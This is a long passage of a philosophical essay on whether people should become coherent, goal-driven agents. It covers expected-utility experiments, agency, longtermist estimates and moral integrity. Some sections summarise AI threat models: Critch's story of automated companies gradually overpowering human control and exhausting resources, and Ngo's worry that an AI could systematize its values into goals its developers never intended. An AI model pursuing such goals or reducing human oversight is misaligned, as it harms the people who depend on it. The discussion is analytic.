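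Human societies also contain processes that continue regardless of who takes part in them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these "robust agent-agnostic processes" in his March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way. The group would probably still have reached the restaurant if one walker had wanted to go home, but would have gone home if everyone had wanted to.

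In Critch's main example, companies begin to use software that makes management decisions. Those that hold back fall behind, and eventually the most automated companies trade mainly with one another. They supply people with so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, the drinking water and the oxygen.

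In one of Critch's variations on the story, the companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The story ends the same way each time, because competition replaces slower methods of production with faster ones regardless of who introduces them. Critch compares this competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat keeping a room at one temperature, and doesn't regard it as an agent. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at finding ways to regulate AI.

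One commenter doubted that the story could happen unless the individual systems were already pursuing the wrong goals. The commenter argued that competition may force companies to produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. A chief executive program that really served its shareholders would warn them before the oxygen ran out. Critch replied that how well systems serve their owners is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls can add up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what mattered, almost nothing would be left. He imagined a board telling its program to consult board members less often, because rival companies were moving faster and the boards had failed to agree on a slower pace.

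This reply shows how people could get an outcome that none of them wanted, but it also makes human choices more important than the name "agent-agnostic" suggests. The outcome would have been different if enough boards had valued caution and found a way to trust one another, though a single cautious board would have made little difference.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems couldn't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments everywhere could become less responsive for the same reason,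 even if every AI system did what its users asked.

By the swap test, people's values would gradually stop making a difference. Economic growth might continue and change the world enormously, but the changes would be much the same whatever people valued. Kulveit and colleagues add that economies, cultures and states can't be relied on to correct one another, because money and political power can spread harmful aims as easily as good ones. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents at once.

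Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, as if people would lose their influence without strikes, new laws or social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI could make it harder by weakening workers' bargaining power and helping governments anticipate protests. But Jedlička is right that people have reversed many trends in history once they understood them. His objection, which assumes that people will act together on what they value, makes gradual disempowerment less certain.

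### The holy madman's reply

The holy madman could reply that every route by which muddled people's values shape the world either depends on someone else's coherence or lasts only until a determined person stops it. This reply is better for some routes than for others.

The vote on the railway yard depended on officials who counted the ballots properly and a council that respected the result, but they only had to follow a procedure, and none of them needed to care about parks. A determined person can take control of a vote more easily when the voters disagree. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a park, a library and a swimming pool. The first ranks them park, library, pool; the second ranks them library, pool, park; and the third ranks them pool, park, library. A majority then prefers the park to the library, the library to the pool, and the pool to the park. A chair who wants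 the park can hold the vote between the library and the pool first. The library wins, then loses to the park. By changing the order, the chair could get either of the other two.

So when a council is divided, the chair's values may be the only ones that count. But in the town where everyone wanted the park, no order of voting would have defeated it. The madman's reply is therefore strong when weak preferences conflict, but not when most of them agree.

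Customs need reliable copying, which the choir got from its treasurer. This too requires steadiness in following rules, but nobody has to pursue the founder's goal with full effort. The reply has only limited force here. Determined people can overturn customs, as Lay tried to do, but the Quakers took decades to give up slavery and Lay had a lot of help. A few committed people may also be too few to change a convention at all.

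It is most convincing about care. The six-year-old gets her bicycle because her parents can carry out a plan, so somebody had to be coherent, though it didn't have to be her. If her parents were as forgetful as Paul, she might not get it, and they could also refuse. But the madman can't claim that the coherent person's own tastes must prevail, since the parents may have no interest in bicycles.

A way of living depends least on goal-directed agents, because people can enjoy music together without anyone pursuing a long-term goal. It is also the easiest for a determined outsider to destroy. A landlord who wants to turn the rehearsal hall into flats can end the singing in a week, and the singers may be too disorganised to stop him.

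But determined people can be overruled too. In Critch's story, a factory owner who refuses on principle to automate would lose her customers to competitors, and the process would continue without her. Her values would be coherent but would change almost nothing outside her factory. Critch observes that talking a whole group out of going to a restaurant is sometimes easier than talking one person out of it. Likewise, the factory owner might achieve more by persuading the whole industry to slow down than by holding out alone, even if some owners agreed only half-heartedly.

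## Are truth and consistent goals worth having for their own sake?

The factory owner who refuses to automate loses her business and changes almost nothing outside it. She may still be glad that she kept to her principles. If so, she values consistency for reasons other than its effects.

Demski's defence of the holy madman relies on people having values like hers. Nesov had objected that the madman is an instrument of his values and not an incarnation of them. But if people value knowing the truth and having goals that fit together, Ruth's life already contains some of what they value, because she checks the evidence about charities every year and organises her life around one aim. As she becomes a better instrument of her values, she also becomes a better incarnation of them in those two respects.

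This reduces what Ruth gives up for coherence, but she still misses the evenings at the theatre that Paul enjoys. She is better off only if truth and unity add more to her life than the things she gave up would have.

### Ends and means

Most arguments for coherence treat it as a means. For example, Robert, the hospital director, needs to value lives consistently because that lets him save more of them. Someone values a thing as an end when they would want it even if it brought them nothing else.

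Many people seem to value truth for its own sake. A widower might find a sealed letter that will tell him whether his wife was ever unfaithful. He can't do anything with the answer, and he expects that it may hurt him. If he opens the letter anyway, he probably just wants to know. But he won't care how many commas it contains, so he doesn't value every truth this way.

Demski argued that truth requires coherent thought. This is partly right, since two beliefs that contradict each other can't both be true. But people can also lose true beliefs by making their beliefs consistent. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson gave the example of an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Suppose the book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or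 about 5 per cent. The author's beliefs can't all be true together, but her admission has about a 95 per cent chance of being true, so she has reason to drop it only if she values consistency more than accuracy. She could avoid the contradiction by replacing each belief with a probability, but few people can keep track of so many.

People can also value unified goals for their own sake. A woman training for a marathon may love the months in which her meals, sleep and weekends all serve one purpose, but she might have loved restoring a steam engine just as much. If she values the unity itself, this value gives her no reason to choose a goal with large effects. If Paul wanted his goals to fit together, he could even stop caring about malaria, which might be easier for him than giving up the theatre.

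### Do people want to follow the axioms?

Researchers have tested whether people value coherence by explaining the axioms of expected utility to them and then watching what they do. The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice included a close relative of the independence axiom. Savage made choices that violated his own theory when he first saw a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, and then convinced himself that he had made an error (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020).

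In a common version of the puzzle, a lottery has 100 tickets. The four options pay these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because D offers a much larger prize and almost the same chance of winning. Under Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle, they should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option they choose. Without tickets 12 to 100, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage changed his choices to fit the axiom, but Allais thought it was reasonable to break it.

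The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which side other people would take in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the puzzle with imaginary prizes, then had each person read an argument against their own choice, whether they had obeyed the axiom or broken it. When everyone chose again, the most common response was still to break the axiom.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. The researchers presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let the rule determine a choice or to make it themselves. Between 82 and 90 per cent selected each axiom. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom,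 such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 11 per cent selected these.

The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. They broke an axiom 30 per cent of the time if they had selected it and 24 per cent of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, the researchers showed the participants each conflict between their selected axioms and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47 per cent of 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom. They gave up the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

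These totals combine very different results for different axioms. People changed their choices in 66 per cent of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34 per cent of conflicts with independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people changed their choices more readily to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this for only two of the six axioms: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also found no such difference for independence in their own online survey of 500 people, where participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts both with the axiom and with its opposite.

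So the results for the kind of axiom that Slovic and Tversky tested disagree less than the headline figure of 47 per cent suggests. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the designs also differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the axioms in abstract terms before anyone chose a lottery, while researchers who follow Slovic and Tversky confront people directly.

Another difference is that Nielsen and Rehbeck gave nobody an argument against the axioms. Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, so the number of people breaking the axiom rose by one.

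It is also unclear how well people understood what they were endorsing. In a new online experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues found that 78 per cent selected the rule about picking A and 51 per cent selected its opposite, so at least 29 per cent selected both. People who had broken a rule they selected corrected, on average, 21 per cent of their violations if the rule was the axiom and 7 per cent if it was the opposite.

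None of this shows that people value consistency as an end. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants not to select a rule if it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option, so someone who selected transitivity may have valued it only as a way of getting the lotteries they liked. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, participants could have resolved it with a few clicks, but in more than a third of cases they didn't. Some may have been tired or confused, but most people don't seem to bring the marathon runner's love of unity to their choices between lotteries.

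### Agents and shmagents

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that valuing unity isn't optional for people, because nobody can be an agent without it. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she distinguishes what a person does from what happens inside them. If a craving moves a smoker's hand while the rest of him resists, the movement is hardly his own action. To act, he has to decide as a whole person, guided by a principle he accepts, and by doing so he makes himself one agent instead of a collection of competing impulses. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, notes that Korsgaard derives two requirements from the nature of agency, that people take the means to their ends and that they act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

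David Enoch replied in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", a creature very similar to an agent but without the aim of unifying itself. It doesn't care whether anyone classifies its movements as actions. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains the objection by comparing agency to chess. Someone who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, but that gives nobody a reason to play. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise bind people only if they have an independent reason to be agents.

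Ferrero answers that people can't leave agency the way they can leave a game of chess. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to try draughts are all things that agents do. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, and so is an agent. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, but they have to use their agency to do either deliberately.

According to *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019), Enoch replied that even if people can't help doing something, it doesn't follow that they should do it. He added that catching the shmagent in a contradiction misses the point, because the shmagent is a way of posing a problem, not a real opponent. Evan Tiffany accepted that people can't escape agency, but only in the minimal sense of being able to act for reasons. Leffler thinks this begs the question against Korsgaard, who believes that agency involves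 much more than that. But he also argues that a sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons without being an agent in Korsgaard's sense.

Paul gives reasons for what he does and sometimes acts on them, so he is already an agent in Tiffany's minimal sense. Even if Ferrero is right that nobody can escape agency, it doesn't follow that Paul has to organise his life around one aim, and Ferrero doesn't try to show that it does. Korsgaard might call Paul a defective agent. But if agency requires full unity, it is hard to see how defective agents can exist, a worry Ferrero mentions. If partial unity is enough, Paul already has it, and he still needs a reason to want more.

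### Is there a reason to be coherent?

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose Paul believes that this week's only choir practice is on Tuesday, and also that it is on Wednesday. Dropping either belief would make him consistent, but only dropping the false one will get him to the hall on the right day. If he checks the notice on the door and believes only the day it supports, he removes the contradiction without needing a separate wish to be consistent. For Kolodny, incoherence is a sign that someone has failed to respond to a reason, and isn't a further failure in itself.

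Intentions work in much the same way. A man who plans to poison his neighbour but hasn't bought any poison isn't doing what his plan requires. Buying poison would make him more coherent, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to buy it, and he has good reason to abandon the plan.

This is a serious objection to the view that all people have a reason to be coherent, whatever their goals. It is a weaker objection to Demski's premise, which says only that people value coherence. The marathon runner's love of unity may give her a reason to pursue it, just as a love of jazz gives someone a reason to go to concerts. But her love of unity gives Paul no reason to change, and if he has good reasons to support both the theatre and the malaria charity, he may not have made any mistake.

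### A life in segments

Elijah Millgram doubts that philosophers can settle how unified people should be by finding out what agency essentially is. Walden describes his comparison between theories of action and styles of computer programming. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and it would be silly to ask which style of program is metaphysically necessary. Millgram thinks people should likewise ask which ways of organising action work well. (Walden himself compares agency to art, whose nature people go on contesting.)

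One way to organise action is to adopt long-term policies about what to count as a reason. Millgram (2013), *Segmented Agency*, uses the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman as its main example of this approach. A university department, for instance, might decide to give great weight to a job applicant's field and none to their rank. A person can adopt similar policies for their own life. On Bratman's account, these policies unify the person over time, and a desire is fully the person's own if their policies endorse it.

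Millgram thinks this describes parts of a life well but a whole life badly. His reason comes from ecology. Weedy species can live in many places without being especially suited to any, while specialised species fit one niche closely but may die out if it disappears. People get some of the benefits of both by specialising in one niche after another. Someone might be a soldier, then a nurse, then a farmer, with different standards for doing well in each job. Millgram calls such people segmented agents.

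In *Agency in search of a function*, Crowe (2018) recounts Millgram's example of a German Jewish philosopher in the early 1930s whose policies suited university life but hadn't prepared him for Nazi rule. Millgram argues that deciding to drop such policies is a supreme example of thinking for oneself, even though the policies can't explain why the decision is the man's own. If he had valued lifelong consistency above everything, he might have kept working until it was too late to leave.

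Millgram's argument doesn't justify Paul's wavering from month to month while his circumstances stay the same. A segmented agent can be as steady as Ruth within each part of life, but the parts may still work against each other, as when someone spends ten years opening coal mines and the next ten closing them. In the step model, the two decades would cancel out. But if the miner changed direction because he learned that coal was doing great harm, he now wants to undo his earlier work, and refusing to do so for the sake of consistency would make things worse.

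Crowe suggests that people who ask whether a desire or action is really someone's own sometimes want to know whether that person is in earnest. He discusses Johannes, the narrator of Søren Kierkegaard's *Seducer's Diary*, who carefully arranges scenes involving other people but avoids any commitment that might anchor him in his own life. Johannes writes about his life as if it were hypothetical. He already plans well, so planning better wouldn't make him earnest. People who admire the holy madman may also admire his earnestness more than his coherence. Paul could be just as earnest each time he gives, even if he forgets the following month.

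### What people give up for consistency

Even people who value truth and consistent goals for their own sake also value other things. Suppose that friendship, music and play would add 90 points to Ruth's life, and truth and consistent goals 10 (the scores are invented). If she gave up friendship, music and play for a single aim, and this doubled her score for truth and consistent goals, her total would fall from 100 to 20. Demski is right that becoming more like an agent sacrifices little of value only if truth and consistent goals count for far more than they do here, or if the agent keeps most of the other things it values.

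A coherent agent can keep its other values, because a utility function can give weight to many things. Paul could decide how much the theatre matters to him compared with malaria, stick to that, and be as coherent as Ruth while still singing in his choir. So valuing coherence as an end does not by itself give someone a reason to become a holy madman.

However, people may change their values by trying to make them coherent. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose Paul keeps his promises, comforts his friends and gives to charity. He notices that all of these usually make people happier, and concludes that he cared about happiness all along. The new principle agrees with nearly all his old judgments and is much easier to apply.

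Then he remembers promising his aunt, before she died, that he would look after her grave. Nobody else visits it, and his visits make nobody happier. Under his old values he would have gone, but the new principle implies that he should spend the afternoon on something else. If he stays away, he may have found out what he really valued, or he may have lost a value because it didn't fit the principle.

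Katja Grace expected a smaller change when agents resolve their conflicts, such as settling on one rate of exchange within the range they already accepted. Adopting a broad principle can take an agent well outside that range, because the principle also applies to cases that the agent's earlier values treated as exceptions or never covered. Ngo is concerned that an AI system could move from the values its developers trained into it to a much broader goal that they never intended.

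Paul's new principle may make him far more effective, and the swap test would then show that his present values have more influence than his old ones did. But by his original standards, some of that influence may be wasted or harmful. He can reduce this risk by treating the promise to his aunt as evidence against the principle, much as a scientist keeps a reliable observation that a neat theory can't explain.

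## Does it settle the matter that most value lies outside one's own life?

Ruth can defend the way she lives even if she doesn't enjoy truth and unity for their own sake. She can admit that she misses the theatre and still think she chose well, because she is one person among about 8 billion. Her own life contains a tiny part of the world's value, so her effect on everyone else seems bound to matter more than what she is like herself. This argument relies on premise 3 of the holy madman's case, that most expected value lies outside the agent's own life. Demski illustrated that premise with an effective altruist's worry about cosmic waste.

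### Counting future people

The worry about cosmic waste goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars, that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then hold 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, and each century of delay in settling it would lose about that many lives. Even with only 10 billion biological people around each star, the loss would be about 10²³ lives a century.

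Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give a more cautious version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, from about a century on. Their estimates of the future population range from 10¹⁴, if humans stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest possibilities dominate the expected number of future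 people. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans settle the whole galaxy adds 10³² to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space travel.

A vast future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that would last once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and their lives are on average well worth living, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is as good as saving a million lives.

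"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares several ways of spending money with distributing mosquito nets, which saves about one life for every $4,000. Its table gives the expected number of lives that $100 would save under each estimate of the future population.

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
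| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With the smallest future population, only spending on AI does better than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI estimate. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, $100 would save only 0.001 of a life with the smallest population. They consider figures that low unreasonable, but accept that others may disagree.

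The totals also depend on how much it matters whether future people exist. In a published *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, called the number of future people guesswork and doubted that creating a life is as good as saving one. Yudkowsky agreed that the two aren't equal, but thought creating a life was more than a tenth as good. A tenfold reduction would hardly matter to an estimate of a trillion lives. But someone who sees no value in creating new people would count only the 8 billion already alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, $100 would then save 0.008 of a life, about a third of what the same money would save if spent on nets.

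### What one person can change

Suppose Ruth gives $10,000 a year for 40 years to buy mosquito nets. If saving a life costs $4,000, her $400,000 saves 100 people. Suppose also that living this way means missing evenings out, friendships and travel, and that this lowers the value of her own life by 40%. If all lives count equally, she gives up 0.4 of a life to save 100, so the good she does far outweighs her loss.

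A man who valued his own life as much as the lives of the other 8 billion people together would value each stranger's life at one eight-billionth of his own. Saving 100 strangers would then be worth 100 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 0.0000000125, of his life to him. By his own standards, he would be foolish to accept a loss worth 0.4 of his life to save them.

Few people are so selfish, but a much milder preference has the same result. Someone who values their own life as much as the lives of 1,000 strangers still places almost all value outside it, since there are 8 billion strangers. But to them, saving 100 lives is worth only 0.1 of their own life, while devotion means sacrificing the equivalent of 0.4. So Premise 3 is true of them, but devotion still isn't worthwhile. In general, if someone values their own life as much as k other lives, saving N people is worth N/k of their own life to them. If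 N is 100 and the sacrifice is 0.4, devotion is worthwhile only if k is below 250.

The answer depends on how much value a person can change, weighted by how much they care about it. If nearly all the value in the universe lay in galaxies too distant for anyone to reach, that value would give nobody a reason to act. A reader of Demski's post missed this in an otherwise useful thought experiment about an altruist who has a week to live and values himself as much as the rest of the universe combined. The reader concluded that the altruist should spend half his money on himself and half on the world. But the money could transform his last week and could improve only a tiny part of the universe, so he should spend it on himself until another dollar would do him almost no good.

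The astronomical estimates can change the answer even for the man who values himself as much as 8 billion others. If he gave $400,000 to AI safety instead of nets, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply the following:

| Future population | Expected lives saved | Worth to him, in lives like his own |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 400,000 | 0.00005 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4 billion | 0.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 4 quadrillion | 500,000 |

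With either of the larger populations, he should accept the loss of 0.4. But this assumes that he cares as much about each future stranger as about each present one. If he instead values himself as much as everyone else who will ever live combined, each stranger matters less to him the more of them there are. Devotion then loses more of what he values than it gains, however large the future is.

These figures also weaken the link between influence and devotion. Suppose Paul gives only $4,000 in his whole life, all of it to AI safety. With the smallest future population, he saves 4,000 lives in expectation, while Ruth saves 100 by giving $400,000 for nets. The choice of cause matters far more than the hundredfold difference in giving. Ruth could still do a hundred times more than Paul by switching to his cause, and since she checks the evidence every year, she is more likely to find the best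 one. But switching would take almost no effort and wouldn't require her to be any more devoted.

Greaves and MacAskill's case is strongest for choices of this kind. They argue that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action breaks no serious moral rule, people ought to choose something close to the best option. They think this clearly applies to choosing a career and to deciding where to give money already set aside for good causes. They are less sure how much people should set aside. Even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, they think most people in rich countries are far below it. Their argument therefore implies that Paul should do a good deal more, but it doesn't show that he should give up 0.4 of his life.

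The value of additional money may also fall as more people give. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on protecting the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal view, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions today. Organising every part of life around the far future requires a more expansive view, and Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

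### Long shots and limited concern

A gift can save many lives in expectation and still have only a very small chance of saving any. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each donor's effect is proportional to their gift, Ruth's $400,000 lowers it by one in 250 million. She would give up 0.4 of her life for a gift that would almost certainly make no difference. If she spent the money on mosquito nets instead, she could be fairly confident of saving about 100 people.

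Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that a large enough prize justifies such a gamble, however unlikely success is.

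However, it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts with a modest but certain benefit and moves through a long series of gambles, each very slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but with a far larger prize. Every step looks like an improvement, but the last gamble has almost no chance of paying out. Someone who accepts every step but prefers the first option to the last has circular preferences, like the victims of money pumps. To avoid this while still preferring the first option, they must refuse some step, which means turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny fall in its probability.

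People sometimes act on small probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that a society that spends $1 billion to lower a risk by one in 100,000 isn't fanatical either. They concede that the case is less clear for an individual. Their closest everyday comparison is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which may lower the risk of death by one in a billion. Ruth's probability of one in 250 million is four times as large. But putting on a seatbelt takes a few seconds, and hardly anyone would give up 40% of their life to avoid a one-in-250-million risk of dying.

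A coherent agent could also refuse such gambles because its utility function has an upper bound. Suppose Ruth cares about other people, but no amount of good done to them could be worth more to her than 1,000 lives like her own. A one-in-250-million chance of saving the whole future is then worth at most 1,000 ÷ 250,000,000, or 0.000004 of her life. The limit would have to be above 100 million lives to justify losing 0.4 of her life. It need not affect her view of nets, since saving 100 people is well within it. She could therefore coherently devote herself to preventing malaria and still refuse to gamble on the whole future.

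Some human concerns do seem to have limits. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* suggests that people could satisfy most of their values with far less than a galaxy's resources. Paul wants good friends and a choir to sing in, and a billion choirs wouldn't suit him much better than one. The essay adds that the few values without such a limit would then largely shape the future of the universe. Concern for strangers could be one of them, since it is hard to say why the billionth life saved should matter less than the first. If Ruth's limit applied to the total good in the world, her reasons for saving someone here could also depend on how many happy people lived in galaxies she would never affect. Greaves and MacAskill consider such dependence implausible.

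### Williams on integrity

So far, we have treated the losses from Ruth's devotion as a quantity to compare with the good she does. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that people can treat their deepest commitments this way. In his contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist who is struggling to find work and has small children to support. A friend can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the research with much more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would conclude that George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

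In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks a utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, but denies that this is obvious. For a utilitarian, it makes no fundamental difference that Jim would be the killer.

Williams argues that some projects and convictions make a person's life their own. If George must abandon his whenever other people's plans change which action has the best outcome, his actions express their projects rather than his own. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. Counting George's distress as another bad consequence doesn't answer the objection, because avoiding distress isn't his reason for opposing the weapons.

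The examples don't show that a person of integrity has more influence. If George takes the job, his opposition to weapons slows the research. If he refuses, it keeps him from taking part, but the research goes faster. By the swap test, his values probably have more effect in the laboratory than outside it. Williams can accept this, since his claim is that it isn't enough to settle what George should do.

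The objection is also weaker against Ruth than it first appears, because preventing malaria is her own project and doesn't take her away from a life she cares about more. But Williams observes that a general project of helping people get what they want is possible only if people want things other than to help each other. The lives Ruth saves would not contain much of value without people like Paul, who want to sing and go to the theatre.

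### Wolf's moral saints

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf asks whether anyone should want to be a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She describes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint is happy whenever other people are, and so gives things up gladly. The Rational Saint wants what most people want but sacrifices it out of duty. Neither has time to read novels, learn the oboe or get better at tennis, because there are always people who need help, such as the hungry. Wolf expects such a life to be strangely barren, and she is glad that neither she nor the people closest to her are saints.

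Ruth is closer to the Rational Saint, because she misses the theatre. Her admirer could reply that the calculation already includes Wolf's complaint as part of the 0.4. But Wolf doesn't think a slightly larger number would resolve it. She holds that people can also judge a life by how interesting, accomplished or admirable it is, and that moral judgments don't automatically override these, so someone can be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral.

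Wolf's argument is a good reason not to treat the holy madman as a model for everyone. It has less force for someone deciding what to do about 100 particular deaths, because dying is a much greater loss than giving up oboe lessons. She also doesn't deny that the saint does more good.

### When aiming at the good makes it harder to reach

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that even a devoted agent can achieve an aim less well by pursuing it directly. He imagines Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring and be less happy overall. Someone who wants Kate to be as happy as possible should therefore want her to care about something other than her happiness.

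The same can happen with the aim of doing as much good as possible. Much of what makes life good comes from loving particular people, and someone who loves her child will sometimes help the child when she could do more for a stranger. If everyone always tried to do the most good, these attachments might weaken, which might make the world worse. Parfit doesn't think this refutes consequentialism, the view that what matters is how good the results are. A consequentialist can want people to have the motives that lead to the best results, even if those motives sometimes lead them to act wrongly.

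Peter Railton develops this reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, because of their jobs. They usually see each other every other week, but one week she sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He could instead have given the fare to a charity that digs wells in villages suffering from drought. That might well have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness.

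Railton distinguishes how we judge actions from how we make decisions. What he calls a sophisticated consequentialist tries to lead the life that does the most good, but doesn't reason about consequences when that would get in the way. Juan makes the trip because he loves Linda, without working out whether love is useful. He still counts as a sophisticated consequentialist if he would try to change his way of life if he concluded it was morally indefensible. Railton accepts that the trip itself may be wrong by consequentialist standards. But if Juan became the kind of man who would have stayed at home, he might do less good over his life.

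The condition on Juan resembles the swap test. His concern for the general good influences him even when he isn't thinking about it, provided he would live differently without it. Someone who watched him for a week might see only a loving husband. So an agent's values can have large effects even if the agent doesn't consciously pursue them all day, which removes one of the madman's apparent advantages.

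Railton's defence covers Paul's theatre-going only if Paul would be ready to change on learning that his habits were doing much less good than others he could adopt. He may not meet that condition, since he agrees with Ruth about malaria and still forgets his donations. Railton also admits that a consequentialist life may be very demanding when the world is in a bad state and few others are helping. If Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates are right, the best character for Juan to have might leave room for fewer train journeys.

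### Slack and exhaustion

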